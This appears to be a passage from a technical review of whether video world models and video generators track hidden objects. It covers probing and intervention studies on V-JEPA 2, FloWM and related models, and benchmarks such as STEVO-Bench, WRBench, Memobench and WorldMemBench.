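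By contrast, a new probe trained on the predictor's output distinguished scenes in which the ball had gone into the box from the controls with at least 99% accuracy. The output therefore contains information about what happened earlier, but not the features that the encoder would produce for a ball in that place. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so this result does not mean that the predictor predicts a ball there.

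### Models that predict pixels and tokens

VideoMAE reconstructs pixels with the contrast rescaled within each patch, which makes a plain ball look much like any other flat area. As a result, when the ball was plain and 64 pixels wide, the control in which no ball was ever shown still came out as "ball" in 73–100% of scenes. Xie and Alanwar solved this by giving the ball a checked pattern.

VideoMAE kept almost nothing of the patterned ball, except briefly when the ball was widest. The larger version kept that ball in 100% of scenes at first and 93% at the next time step, then in 13% and then in none. It did much worse with smaller balls, and the smaller versions kept a ball in at most 13% of scenes. VideoMAE predicts pixels, which preserved the ball no better than predicting features did.

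Cosmos-Predict1 gives a probability for each video token, which allows a different measure. For the moment when the box opens, the researchers calculated

evidence = log P(tokens with the ball) − log P(tokens without the ball).

They then subtracted the evidence in a control scene from the evidence in the main scene. The difference is in nats, the units of natural logarithms, so a difference of 20 nats means the odds in favour of the ball are e²⁰ (about 485 million) times higher. The numbers are this large because they add up many tokens, and they should not be taken as Cosmos's confidence that the ball is there.

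| Box | Time hidden | Evidence above exit control (nats) | Scenes with positive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +20.7 | 97% |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +18.7 | 87% |
| Moving | 1.07 s | −2.7 | 53% |
| Moving | 2.13 s | −10.3 | 23% |

Cosmos therefore kept track of a ball in a stationary box for at least two seconds, but not of one in a moving box. Without the exit control, Cosmos would have seemed to pass the moving-box test too, because the comparison with a box that had never held a ball gave +20.1 nats after 1.07 seconds.

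The figure of −10.3 is odd because a model with no memory of the ball should score about zero, and the 95% interval, from −17.4 to −3.6, excludes zero. The researchers have no explanation. They used only 30 scenes, at a lower resolution than Cosmos was trained on, so the exact values deserve less weight than the contrast between the two boxes.

This contrast matches Shamsian and colleagues' distinction between hidden and carried objects. V-JEPA 2 failed with both kinds of box, so its problem was not limited to carried objects.

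### Three thousand steps of training

A small amount of extra training greatly changed the results. Xie and Alanwar kept V-JEPA 2's encoder unchanged and trained its predictor for 3,000 steps on drawn scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. ViT-H then predicted the ball inside the box in 100% of scenes at every delay up to 2.93 seconds, whether or not the box moved. It predicted a ball in at most 2% of the control scenes.

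The training scenes came from the same drawing program as the test scenes, so a high score is unsurprising. When the researchers replaced the drawn background with natural video, the score was 97% at the shortest delay and 85% at the longest. This is some evidence that the training carries over to scenes that look different, although the ball and box were still drawings.

They describe what the predictor learned as a prior, a standing assumption that hidden objects are still there. A model with a belief state would revise this assumption if the hidden area turned out to be empty.

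To test this, the researchers went back to the moving ball without a box and showed the band empty in the last four frames. The predictor trained on boxes still placed the ball in the hidden part of the clip in 65–100% of scenes up to 1.6 seconds. Another model, which they had trained on videos of real hands, did so in 80–100% of scenes throughout the gap, including just before the empty band appeared.

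The second result is stronger evidence of a fixed assumption. If the ball was equally likely to vanish at any point in the 3.2-second gap, it would probably still be there for the first half, or 1.6 seconds. The box-trained predictor's answers could therefore be reasonable up to that point. It is much harder to justify predicting a ball right up to the moment when the band is visibly empty.

Not all training had this effect. The researchers trained another predictor for 20,000 steps on natural video, mostly with masks that hid part of the picture from some moment onwards. Without later evidence, it kept a moving ball in 63% of scenes at 0.8 seconds. When the end of the clip showed the band empty, this fell to 5%. When the end showed the ball, it kept the ball in at least 32% of scenes across the whole gap. So a predictor of this kind can use later evidence to revise its prediction for an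 earlier moment.

### Keeping still and keeping moving

That predictor kept a moving ball for longer than the original did, but it put the ball in the wrong place because it had learned to keep a hidden ball still. The researchers added a third world for comparison, in which the ball stopped where it was last seen. At 0.8 seconds, the prediction was nearest to this world in 77% of scenes and nearest to the world with the moving ball in only 18%.

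They then trained the encoder and predictor of ViT-L together for 16,000 steps. Some runs used only masks that cover the same area in every frame, as in V-JEPA 2's original training. Another run used a mixture that included masks starting partway through the clip, along with a few drawn box scenes. The last three columns show which of the three worlds the prediction was nearest to after 0.8 seconds. All figures are percentages of scenes.

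| Further training | Kept stationary ball at 1.07 s | Moving | Stopped | Gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 3 | 97 |
| Same-area masks, first run | 28 | 45 | 37 | 18 |
| Same-area masks, second run | 37 | 27 | 57 | 17 |
| Same-area masks, internet video | 15 | 72 | 17 | 12 |
| Mixture of masks | 100 | 10 | 82 | 8 |

The model trained on internet video usually continued the ball's motion but rarely kept a ball that was standing still. The model trained on the mixture did the reverse. These results suggest that a model can learn to continue a hidden object's motion without first learning to remember where it is, and vice versa.

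The two runs with same-area masks on the same video also gave different results, one favouring a moving ball and the other a stopped one. There are too few runs to tell which training method produces which behaviour.

### The benchmark score goes up anyway

The 3,000 steps of box training also raised ViT-H's score on the original IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%, or 33 more of the 360 pairs. This appears to confirm that the model had learned something general about hidden objects. To check, Xie and Alanwar trained the predictor on other versions of the drawn scenes, none of which masked the inside of an opening box. That masking is what trains the model to predict a ball there.

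| Training scenes | IntPhys, two context frames (%) | IntPhys, lowest surprise (%) | Kept moving ball at 1.07 s (%) | Kept ball in closed box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 70.0 | 3 | 0–17 |
| Box training | 93.3 | 91.4 | – | 100 |
| Objects move normally | 94.3 | 93.3 | 88 | 0–30 |
| Nothing moves | 93.8 | 90.6 | 18 | 0–30 |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7 | 91.0 | 58 | 0–30 |

Training without box masks raised the IntPhys score just as much, although the model still didn't learn to keep a ball in a box. Training on scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame still raised the score by 4.5 points. Only the background in those scenes lasted from one frame to the next, so they could not have taught the model that objects persist. Much of the gain probably came from the model getting used to the look of computer-drawn scenes.

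The IntPhys scores also did not match the two-world test results. With two context frames, the model trained on still scenes scored almost as high as the one trained on normal motion, but it kept a moving ball in only 18% of scenes, compared with 88% for the other model. Scores on the harder IntPhys 2 did not improve after box training.

The IntPhys comparison between training methods is more reliable than the scores themselves. This version of Garrido and colleagues' rule, which takes the lowest surprise over several context lengths, gave 70% for the original ViT-H, far below the 87–98% that other researchers have published for V-JEPA models. ViT-L and ViT-g scored only 61.4% and 54.2% with two context frames, and nobody has explained why they were so far behind ViT-H.

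The jumping scenes also create a problem for the two-world test. After training on them, ViT-H kept a stationary ball in 88–100% of scenes, compared with 41% on average before. It kept a moving ball in 58% of scenes at 1.07 seconds, the same score as copying the last view. If training on objects that don't persist can produce this result, the original model may have failed partly because the drawings were unfamiliar. It may already have been able to copy a hidden object forward in familiar kinds of scenes. Xie and Alanwar accept that their test cannot separate learned persistence from a combination of copying and familiarity with the drawings. Testing the same models on scenes from a different drawing program would help distinguish these explanations.

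### Coins, hands and magic tricks

The researchers also ran a more realistic test, using first-person videos of hands opening and closing, with a coin drawn on the open palm. In some videos the coin was still there when the hand reopened, in others it had been removed 0.8 seconds before the hand closed, and in others there was no coin at all.

Here the encoder itself lost the object. A probe detected the coin from the hand's features with 75–89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56–59% once the hand had closed. The good results with drawn boxes therefore don't carry over to real hands, which change shape as they close and may be harder for the encoder to link to what was in them.

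At first, the researchers trained only the predictor, on clips with and without a coin. The model then predicted a coin in 75% of the cases where the hand still held one, and in 100% of the cases where the coin had been removed. It had learned to predict a coin in a hand that had once held one. The exit control is designed to catch this kind of mistake, which a test without cases where the coin was removed would have counted as success.

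They corrected this by training the encoder as well and adding clips in which the coin was removed. The final model predicted a coin in all eight test clips where the hand held one, and in none where the coin had been removed or had never been there. For two people whose videos were not in the training data, it predicted the coin in 75–100% of cases when it was there and never when it was not. But there were only four clips of these people, and only two could be used to test a removed coin. The model did less well on hands from videos of magic tricks, predicting a coin in 56% of cases when it was there, about 40% when it had been removed and 26% when there had never been one.

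The training also lowered the model's IntPhys score to between 27% and 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers did not measure whether any of their training methods made V-JEPA 2 worse at its other tasks, such as recognising actions.

Magic tricks offered another possible test, because people had already rated how surprising each moment was. Xie and Alanwar measured V-JEPA 2's surprise in six ways, and none matched the human ratings better than the amount of movement in the picture did. However, only 3 of the 99 surprising moments in one collection came within a second of a closed hand opening, so most of the tricks did not test memory for an object in a hand.

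Apart from the coins, all the results for hidden objects come from one drawing program, in which a ball moves along one line at one speed. The researchers have not yet run the two-world test on real video of objects going out of sight. They suggest using an existing set of filmed cup games, in which a person hides an object under one of several cups and moves the cups around.

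## Is the hidden object stored in the model, or worked out by the readout?

A probe on V-JEPA 2's encoder could tell that a closed box held a ball, yet the model's predictor left the ball out when the box opened, as Xie and Alanwar found. Whether such a model "has" the ball depends on what one means. Suppose a ball has rolled behind the left half of a screen. A researcher might make any of these claims:

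- A probe can recover "left" from the model's internal activity.
- The model's output reflects the fact, so it predicts a ball on the left when the screen drops.
- Changing the internal activity that stands for "left" makes the model predict a ball on the right.

As the closed box shows, a probe can succeed even when the model's prediction is wrong, and a correct prediction does not show which internal numbers produced it. To find out whether the numbers the probe reads affect the prediction, a researcher has to intervene by changing them and letting the model continue running.

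### What a probe can work out for itself

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight and adds up the results:

estimate = W h + b,

where h is the activity, and W and b come from training on scenes with known answers. The model itself stays fixed. Larger probes are neural networks in their own right, which can combine numbers in more complicated ways.

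A larger probe can find information that the model stores in a complicated form, but it can also work out a position that the model never computed. Suppose a model stores only the place where the ball vanished, x₀, its velocity, v, and the number of steps since then, t. The ball is now at x₀ + vt, but the model has not computed this and may never do so. A neural-network probe can learn to multiply v by t and add x₀, which gives the ball's current position accurately. Even a linear probe can do this if every test hides the ball for exactly ten steps, because x₀ + 10v is a weighted sum of x₀ and v.

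In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed using control tasks to check probes of language models. They gave every word a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so a probe that learns them must be memorising. If a probe does much better on the real task than on the control task, memorisation is unlikely to explain its success.

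A control task would not detect a probe that computes the hidden object's position as x₀ + vt, because that rule also works on new scenes. A researcher can test for this by limiting what the probe can combine and measuring how far its accuracy falls.

### Two ways to read the same memory

McMillen and Yilmaz made this comparison on FloWM, a world model designed to remember objects outside the camera's view. Its test world is a room where six coloured blocks slide across the floor and bounce off the walls, each moving one cell per step along one axis. FloWM receives 70 frames from a moving camera, then predicts 70 more steps from the camera's movements alone. At each of these steps, a probe predicts which floor cell each block is in. Guessing would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

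FloWM's memory is a map of the floor from above, with 33 by 33 cells and 256 learned features in each. The memory holds five copies of this map, one for each built-in velocity: standing still, or moving one cell per step in one of four directions. During prediction, each step has four parts:

1. FloWM shifts each copy by its own velocity, and shifts or turns all of them to allow for the camera's movement.
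2. A learned filter mixes the copies, so that a block that bounces can pass from one copy to another.
3. A decoder draws the predicted camera picture from the cells in view.
4. FloWM writes this picture back into the same cells, as it did with the real frames earlier.

In FloWM, a block behind the camera keeps moving across the map. The model never stores the block's position as a number, so only a probe can read it.

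One of the two probes is linear and reads a single cell at a time, so it can find a block only if the memory stores the block in the right cell. The other is a convolutional network that reads the whole map. It has about 7 million parameters for each block colour, which is more than half the number in FloWM.

McMillen and Yilmaz also compare FloWM with the Kalman-filter memory described earlier, an object tracker that stores each block's position and velocity as numbers. The tracker has a large advantage because the simulator gives it information that FloWM must work out from pixels, including the outline of each visible block, its position to within about a pixel, and the location of the walls. At scoring time, the simulator also identifies which track belongs to which block. The tracker is therefore useful as a reference point but could not be used on a robot.

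| Memory and readout | Blocks in view (%) | Blocks out of view (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FloWM, single-cell probe | 95.7 | 66.1 |
| FloWM, convolutional probe | 96.5 | 88.6 |
| Tracker, no probe needed | 90.9 | 90.8 |

For blocks out of view, FloWM is either about level with the tracker or 25 points behind it, depending on the probe. About a quarter of the out-of-view blocks that the convolutional probe finds can be found only by using neighbouring cells or combining features nonlinearly. The memory may spread information about these blocks across several cells, which the larger probe can combine, or the probe may have learned enough about how blocks move to correct errors in the memory. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the probes differ in both size and how much of the map they cover. Testing a linear probe that also uses neighbouring cells would help distinguish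 them.

The scores for blocks in view are higher, but they do not measure memory alone. FloWM receives no frames during prediction, so "in view" only means that the camera would be pointing at the block, and the model gets no new evidence about it. Even so, the convolutional probe finds blocks in view 8 points more often than blocks out of view. The gap is still 7 to 10 points among blocks last seen equally long ago, at least five steps back, so more recent sightings do not explain it.

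McMillen and Yilmaz attribute the gap to FloWM writing its own drawings back into the map. When a block came into view during prediction, the probe's accuracy rose from 89.6% to 94.2%, while the tracker's stayed at about 90.5%. The drawing probably puts the block into its own cell, where a probe can find it easily, though it adds no information about where the block is. The researchers tried to confirm this by reading the map just before each write. The test was inconclusive because they had trained the probe on maps read after the write, and it did worse on maps read before the write even for blocks that stayed in view.

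### Blocks that move diagonally

McMillen and Yilmaz then let the blocks move diagonally or at two cells per step, motions that FloWM's five velocities do not cover. The table shows the percentage of out-of-view blocks found, with the larger probe reading FloWM's map.

| Memory | Built-in velocity | Diagonal | Two cells per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloWM as released | 72.7 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| FloWM fine-tuned on the new motion | 39.1 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
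| Tracker limited to speeds 0 and 1 | 89.9 | 93.1 | 4.9 |
| Tracker also allowed speed 2 | 91.0 | 94.1 | 93.9 |

The tracker has built-in assumptions as well. It rounds the speed along each axis to the nearest allowed value so that small errors in velocity don't build up. The original values of 0 and 1 happen to cover diagonal blocks, which move one cell along each axis. They do not cover the faster blocks, and the tracker loses those too. With no rounding, it finds 60% of them. The main difference is that the tracker needs only one more allowed speed to fix this, whereas FloWM would need 25 copies of its map to have a built-in velocity for every motion in the test.

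The released FloWM model's error in predicting camera frames was 23 times higher with the new motion. Measuring that error requires no probe, so the model's low scores may not be due to the probe alone. The result for the fine-tuned model is less clear, because fine-tuning halved the frame error but the probe still found few diagonal blocks.

Part of that shortfall may come from the probe. When McMillen and Yilmaz trained probes for the released model on the new motion, the probes found 93% of blocks in their own training videos but only 6% in fresh ones. Control tasks are meant to expose this kind of memorising, and because of it a low score may understate what the memory holds. McMillen and Yilmaz also could not fully reproduce FloWM's published accuracy when they trained it themselves, so their results do not show that it cannot learn diagonal motion.

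### Where physical variables appear in V-JEPA 2

FloWM's map has a known layout, so a researcher knows where to look for a block. V-JEPA 2 has no built-in place for objects, so Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained separate probes on every layer of its encoder. One set of linear probes classified IntPhys videos as possible or impossible. Their accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, then rose sharply to around 85–95% about a third of the way through the encoder. This happened in all three sizes of the model, and for permanence as well as the other principles.

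The possible and impossible videos in each IntPhys set contain the same frames, so a linear probe can beat chance only once the encoder has combined information across frames.

Accuracy peaked in the middle third of the encoder and then declined towards the output. V-JEPA 2's predictor learns to match the output, so it may be learning from features that have lost some of this information. Consistent with this, when Joseph and colleagues trained new predictors on each layer's features, those trained on the middle layers did best on IntPhys.

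The researchers also probed for the motion of a single ball in plain view. Speed and the size of the acceleration were readable from the earliest layers, but the direction of motion became reliably readable only about a third of the way through, where the plausibility judgment also appeared. The parts of the activity that carried direction and plausibility overlapped no more than random parts would, which suggests that the model doesn't use the ball's direction to judge whether its path is possible. Unlike the tracker, V-JEPA 2 doesn't seem to keep one record of a ball's motion for every purpose.

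In the layers where the rise occurs, Joseph and colleagues then stopped the encoder from combining patches up to three time steps apart. Accuracy on the IntPhys probe fell from 78% to 52%, while accuracy at recognising still images fell only from 34% to 30%. This shows that the encoder needs to combine patches across these short time spans to build the information. It does not show that the predictor uses the information, because the result was measured with a probe.

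### Do video generators know more than they show?

Some researchers argue that video generators contain physical knowledge that never appears in their videos. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati and colleagues took videos from IntPhys and InfLevel and ran three diffusion generators backwards, from each finished video towards the noise it could have come from. They recorded the generators' internal activity and trained linear probes on it to classify each video, on its own, as possible or impossible. Probes on the best generator, Wan, averaged 81% across the two benchmarks, compared with 71% for V-JEPA 2. Probes on Wan's input, a compressed version of the video, scored 50%, so the researchers concluded that the generator constructs the physical information itself.

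These probes were tested on the benchmarks' videos, not on videos the generators produced, so the high scores do not show that a generator contains the right answer while it is producing an impossible event.

Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, set out to find hidden knowledge of this kind in models that turn a sentence into an animated human figure. At each step of removing noise, such a model computes an estimate of the finished motion from its internal activity. A fair test of whether the model knows more than it shows is therefore to read this estimate as carefully as the activity, and to measure

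gain = accuracy(estimate + activity) − accuracy(estimate).

With the usual method, the activity seemed to predict the figure's balance in the finished motion better than the estimate did. A fifth of the way through, a linear probe on one layer's activity had an R² of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect. Calculating balance directly from the estimate gave 0.78, and a linear probe on the estimate gave 0.72. Ghorbani then tried the same range of linear and nonlinear readouts on both the activity and the estimate, and tuned them all in the same way.

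| Property of the finished motion | Estimate | One layer | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance (R²) | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 | 0.000 |
| Fall rate during jumps (R²) | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 | 0.077 |

The layer's advantage disappeared for balance and for whether the figure was in the air. The test could have found a small advantage in balance, because it detected an artificial signal of 0.005 that Ghorbani planted in the layer's activity. The layer kept an advantage for the rate at which a jumping figure falls, but this had dropped below 0.02 by the time the model had done 60% of its steps.

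Ghorbani also re-examined the claim that Wan's input lacks physical information. The generator computes its activity from the compressed video and the text prompt, so that activity can't contain any information about whether the video is possible that wasn't already in those inputs. On IntPhys, linear readouts of the compressed video were close to chance, as expected from the way the benchmark reuses its frames. But when Ghorbani first calculated how much each part of the picture changed from one moment to the next, a linear readout got 78% of pairs right, which shows that the compressed video did contain the information, in a form that a linear readout could not use directly.

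This undermines the claim that the generator creates the information, but the generator may still make it easier to read. Ghorbani's best readout of the compressed video was right 62% of the time when judging single videos, well below the 81% for Wan's internal activity, though the 81% is an average over two benchmarks.

The 78% is also a reason to be careful about using IntPhys to test memory. Ghorbani's readout only adds up changes between neighbouring moments, so it has no memory of its own for a hidden ball. Many of the impossible videos can probably be identified from something close to the moment of the violation, and a probe on a video model could pick up the same clue.

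A comparison like Ghorbani's needs extra care with hidden objects, because a ball behind a screen doesn't appear in the estimated frame even if the model has tracked it perfectly, whereas a figure's balance is visible in the estimated motion. A fair comparison uses the model's estimate of the whole clip, including the frames after the screen drops.

### Changing the hidden variable

Interventions are only informative if the researcher measures their effect on the right thing. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained a linear probe to detect impossible videos from the sixth of VideoMAE's 12 layers, and then added the probe's own weights, w, to the activity there. The same probe's verdict moved to "impossible" or "possible" as Alam chose. But the score had to change, because

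w · (h + αw/‖w‖) = w · h + α‖w‖,

whatever the model does with its activity afterwards. Alam found no effect from adding the weights in later layers, and took this as evidence that the physics is localised. A change in a later layer cannot affect a probe on an earlier one, so this result was guaranteed as well.

Joseph and colleagues used a better check when they altered the direction of a ball's motion inside V-JEPA 2. They read the result with a separate probe trained on different videos. Changing the activity along the directions of 20 probes reduced the average gap between this probe's reading and the new direction from 83 degrees to 12. Using only one to five probes had much less effect, so the model evidently spreads this information widely. The researchers did not check whether the change also altered the ball's motion in the predictor's output.

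*The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports an intervention that does affect the output. The researchers added noise to one block of a generator's network at a time and again used their probes to measure how much less plausible the resulting video became. In Wan, noise in the early blocks did the most damage, although the probes had worked best on block 22 of 30. The block where a fact is easiest to read is therefore not necessarily the one where noise most affects the output. However, noise is an imprecise test because it disturbs everything that passes through a block.

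In *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested three small models that receive lists of object positions and velocities instead of video. Each model observed eight frames and predicted the next eight. Liu and Chen removed the part of the model's activity that lined up with a readout for object permanence, then measured the change in prediction error while an object was hidden. The removal affected the predictions, but comparisons with controls, such as removing random directions, gave mixed results, so the effect may not be specific to hidden objects. Removing information also can't show that a model would predict the object somewhere else if its stored position were different.

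In *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), the same two researchers changed what a model stored instead of deleting it. They used a small world model of two moving objects, with an internal state of 192 numbers. A single edit to that state gave an object a new velocity, and the model's predictions followed the new path for the next 12 steps without further observations. The model could observe the object when they made the edit, so this did not test a hidden object.

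The result also complicates the use of probes, because a probe trained at one moment might fail to detect a fact at the next, even though the model still has it and its predictions still depend on it. The edit was confined to four internal directions. One step later, only 1–14% of the change still lay in those directions, while 87–97% lay in the directions to which the model's own dynamics had carried them.

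A video model could be tested directly by making this kind of edit while a ball is behind a screen, changing the ball's stored position from left to right. When the screen drops, the model should predict a ball on the right and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. Random edits of the same size should not have this effect. If the ball still appears on the left, the prediction may not depend on what the probe was reading, or the edit may have missed other copies of the same information. The second explanation is a serious possibility in a model that spreads a ball's direction of motion over dozens of dimensions.

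## Do generated worlds go on changing while nobody is looking?

Butter in a hot pan keeps melting when a curtain hides it. In the strictest test of whether video generators continue such hidden processes, the best one did so correctly in fewer than one clip in ten.

Researchers judge video generators by the clips they produce. Those outside the companies behind Veo and Sora can't compute a surprise score, because that requires an error or a probability from the model, and the companies give outside users only the finished clip. Researchers also have no matched pair of videos to compare, because the generator makes up the whole event, including whatever hides the object. They therefore ask for a process that starts, goes out of sight and comes back into view, and check whether it progressed while hidden.

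A clip is evidence about hidden objects only if the process goes out of sight, which the cat in the earlier example never did.

### Curtains, cardboard and dark rooms

Ma and colleagues published their benchmark, STEVO-Bench, in March 2026. Each of its 225 tasks has a starting image and a prompt that asks for a process to start and then be hidden. For example, a finger might tip over the first domino in a row. With general video generators, a curtain, cardboard or darkness hides the process. With camera-controlled generators, which accept a camera path as input, the camera turns away and back, for instance 30 steps to the right and then 30 to the left. Other processes include a burning match, a silkworm eating a leaf and a wine glass falling off a table in the dark.

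Gemini 3.1 Pro judges each clip by answering five separate questions:

- Did the requested action happen and take effect?
- Was the main object completely out of sight for a sustained period during the process?
- Did the process move forward in that time?
- Did anything physically impossible happen?
- Did the scene otherwise stay the same?

A clip must pass all five checks to succeed. A process that stops does not count as a failure in the physics check, so a frozen scene can pass that check but will fail the progress check. To pass the progress check, a clip needs a "yes" from each of three separate runs of the judge.

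| Generator | Camera-controlled? | Success (%) | Progress (%) | Physics (%) | Scene stays the same (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | no | 8.7 | 17.4 | 82.6 | 66.5 |
| Sora 2 Pro | no | 8.1 | 13.1 | 85.5 | 69.7 |
| Wan 2.2 | no | 0.9 | 7.7 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| Genie 3 | yes | 0.0 | 2.9 | 15.2 | 27.3 |
| LingBot-World | yes | 0.0 | 3.4 | 40.7 | 76.3 |
| HY-WorldPlay | yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 72.2 | 88.2 |

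None of the four camera-controlled models in the study succeeded even once. HY-WorldPlay never moved a hidden process forward, but it was the best at keeping the rest of the scene the same, which is easier when the process doesn't advance. When camera-controlled models did keep a process going, they tended to ignore the camera path. In one clip, the camera should have turned right during a rocket launch but tilted up to follow the rocket instead. Ma and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because videos with varied camera paths often come from computer renderings of scenes in which nothing moves.

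To check whether hiding the process causes the failures, the researchers also asked Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro to show processes in full view. The process moved forward in 84.6% of these clips, compared with 17.4% when it was hidden. The success rate was 46.2% in full view and 12.4% when hidden. In one example, an air mattress with an open valve goes flat in full view but stops deflating once the lights go out. So the generators can usually draw the process but often fail to continue it when it is hidden.

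The exact size of this gap is less certain. Both percentages for visible processes are multiples of 1/13, so they may come from only a few clips. The percentages for hidden processes are supposed to be averages over the two models, but the models' separate scores average 15.3% and 8.4% instead. Hidden progress is also harder to judge, because a process that advances only slightly behind a curtain may look much the same afterwards. These problems seem too small to explain a difference of 67 points.

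Many general generators produce all the frames of a short clip together, so the frames from before the curtain are still available when the model generates the ones after it. Forgetting is therefore not an obvious explanation either. Ma and colleagues point out that the frames showing only the curtain carry no information about the process. They suggest that a design in which every frame exchanges information with every other may handle such gaps poorly.

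### Did the object come back, and was its state right?

WRBench, which Lu and colleagues released in June 2026, separates these two questions. It covers 23 models and 9,600 clips, based on 25 kinds of scene, such as a kitchen or a loading dock. In each clip, a person or animal does something, such as folding a blanket, knocking over a cup or, in the earlier example, jumping onto a bed. The camera either stays still or turns away and back.

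A clip's ending is scored only if a multimodal language model finds that the target was out of sight for a meaningful time, came back, and is clear enough to judge. Just 2,073 clips, or 22%, passed this check.

A second model then answers yes-or-no questions to score the target's position and state when it comes back into view. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 that the cat is on the bed and 0.4 that the cat is still on the floor. The cat should have left the floor, so the second probability becomes 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the clip's score is the average, 0.65. Because the score averages probabilities, a model with an average of 0.65 has not necessarily got 65% of its endings right.

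Without the gate, some of the models whose targets rarely leave view and return would look best. Hailuo 2.3 had the highest score for position while the target was in view, at 0.891, but its target left and came back in only 6.3% of clips because its camera hardly turned. Gen3C builds a three-dimensional record of the scene from a source video and redraws it from new angles. Its target left and came back in 73% of clips, yet its score for state on return was 0.640, almost the same as Hailuo's 0.642.

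Similarly, turning the camera from right to left instead of left to right raised the share of returns that could be judged from 13% to 40%, but changed the score for the target's state on return by less than 0.01. Getting the target out of the picture and back is evidently a different ability from bringing it back in the right state.

Image quality is also a poor guide to whether the target will be right when it returns. WRBench measures visual integrity, which falls when objects disappear, shapes collapse or the video cuts to another scene. Across the 23 models, its correlation with the score for state on return is only about 0.35, calculated from the published averages. Models that draw an event more accurately in view also tend to do better on its ending. These correlations are substantial, ranging from 0.60 to 0.79, although Lu and colleagues describe the link as weak. Some wrong endings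 therefore probably reflect trouble with the event itself.

Several of these averages come from very few clips. The highest score for state on return, 0.777, comes from a model in the Wan family, but the target returned in a way that could be judged in only 1% of that model's clips.

### Changes in place

In each event, WRBench separately varies whether the target moves to a new place and whether its state changes. The table shows the average scores.

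| Event | Judgeable returns (%) | Position, in view | Position on return | State on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.2 | 0.820 | 0.678 | 0.618 |
| Moves only | 22.9 | 0.825 | 0.705 | 0.668 |
| Changes in place | 20.5 | 0.697 | 0.601 | 0.547 |
| Both | 18.9 | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.603 |

The models did worst on objects that changed without moving. In one clip, a blanket that someone was folding came back with the wrong folds. In another, a cup that should have been lying on its side was upright again. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can track a moved object's new location against the fixed background, but has no such cue when an object changes in place. When the camera turned from right to left, both kinds of target came back in about 40% of clips, but the changes in place still scored lower, so how often the targets came back does not explain the difference.

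However, these events were also harder to draw in full view. Lu and colleagues compared models event by event and found that adding a change of state lowered the position score by 0.114 while the target was visible and by 0.075 when it returned. So the lower scores on return do not show that hidden changes are especially hard to remember. Testing the same events with a still camera and with a turning one would help separate the difficulty of drawing a change from the difficulty of remembering it.

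### Comparing with a recorded ending

*Memobench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a recording of how each event should end, which STEVO-Bench and WRBench lack. In each of its 360 reference clips, a target leaves view as the camera turns, then returns. Of these clips, 196 show moving figures animated in the game engine Unreal Engine. In the other 164, filmed indoors, a physical process such as salt dissolving or a candle burning continues while the camera points elsewhere. The generator receives the first frame, a description and, if it accepts one, the camera path.

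A segmentation program, which finds objects that match a text description, then looks for the target in every frame from the moment it should be back. Its reappearance score is

S = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n,

where n is the number of those frames and p is the program's confidence that the target is in a frame, or zero if it finds nothing. HY-WorldPlay scored highest of the ten models, at 0.58. LTX-Video scored 0.33, more than several camera-controlled models, partly because its camera barely moved and the target never left the picture. Stable Virtual Camera had the opposite problem. In 80 clips with large camera turns, it followed the path better than any other model in the comparison, but its reappearance score was only 0.01.

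The reappearance score measures whether the target is recognisable, not whether its state is right, so a candle that has not burned down at all still counts as a candle. A higher score can therefore be misleading. When Chen and colleagues withheld the first frame from the larger version of Wan 2.2, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.53, even though the clips matched the references much less well. The clips were consistent with a scene the model had invented, not with the scene in the reference clip.

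Matching frames against the reference has a different weakness, because a generator that starts from one frame may reasonably show a person walking faster than in the recording, or a candle burning more slowly. All eight models in one comparison matched the reference less well after the target returned than before it left. Even a perfect generator would show some of this drop, since its clip could drift away from the recording over time.

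Chen and colleagues also sorted LingBot-World's mistakes by type. The target disappeared in 85 of the 196 game-engine clips and gradually turned into something else in 83 of the 164 filmed scenes. It returned to an earlier state in only seven clips, although their list of types had no category for a process that stopped.

### Newer models and a conflicting result

Veo 3, Sora 2 Pro and Genie 3 date from 2025. *WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine world models, including three newer ones from July and August 2026: LingBot-World v2, Matrix-Game 3.5 and Evoke. Most of its 260 cases concern people, objects and places that should stay the same, but 60 involve a process that should continue while the camera is turned away.

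An automated judge first decides whether the process visibly starts before the camera turns. If not, the clip scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of eight yes-or-no questions that come out right. The overall score is therefore

share of processes started × average score once started.

| Model | Processes started | Score once started | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World | 56 of 60 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
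| LingBot-World v2 | 53 of 60 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Evoke | 49 of 60 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 19 of 60 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 23 of 60 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 3 of 60 | 0.92 | 0.05 |

HY-WorldPlay came first on all seven measures of keeping things the same but started fewer than a third of the processes. This fits the frozen scenes it produced in STEVO-Bench. Among the newer versions, Matrix-Game 3.5 improved on Matrix-Game 3, but LingBot-World v2 did worse than its predecessor.

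LingBot-World's score of 0.81 on WorldMemBench is hard to reconcile with its results on STEVO-Bench, where the model moved a hidden process forward in 3.4% of clips and never fully succeeded. The scoring may explain some of the difference. WorldMemBench gives credit for each question separately, and a process may be well under way before the camera turns.

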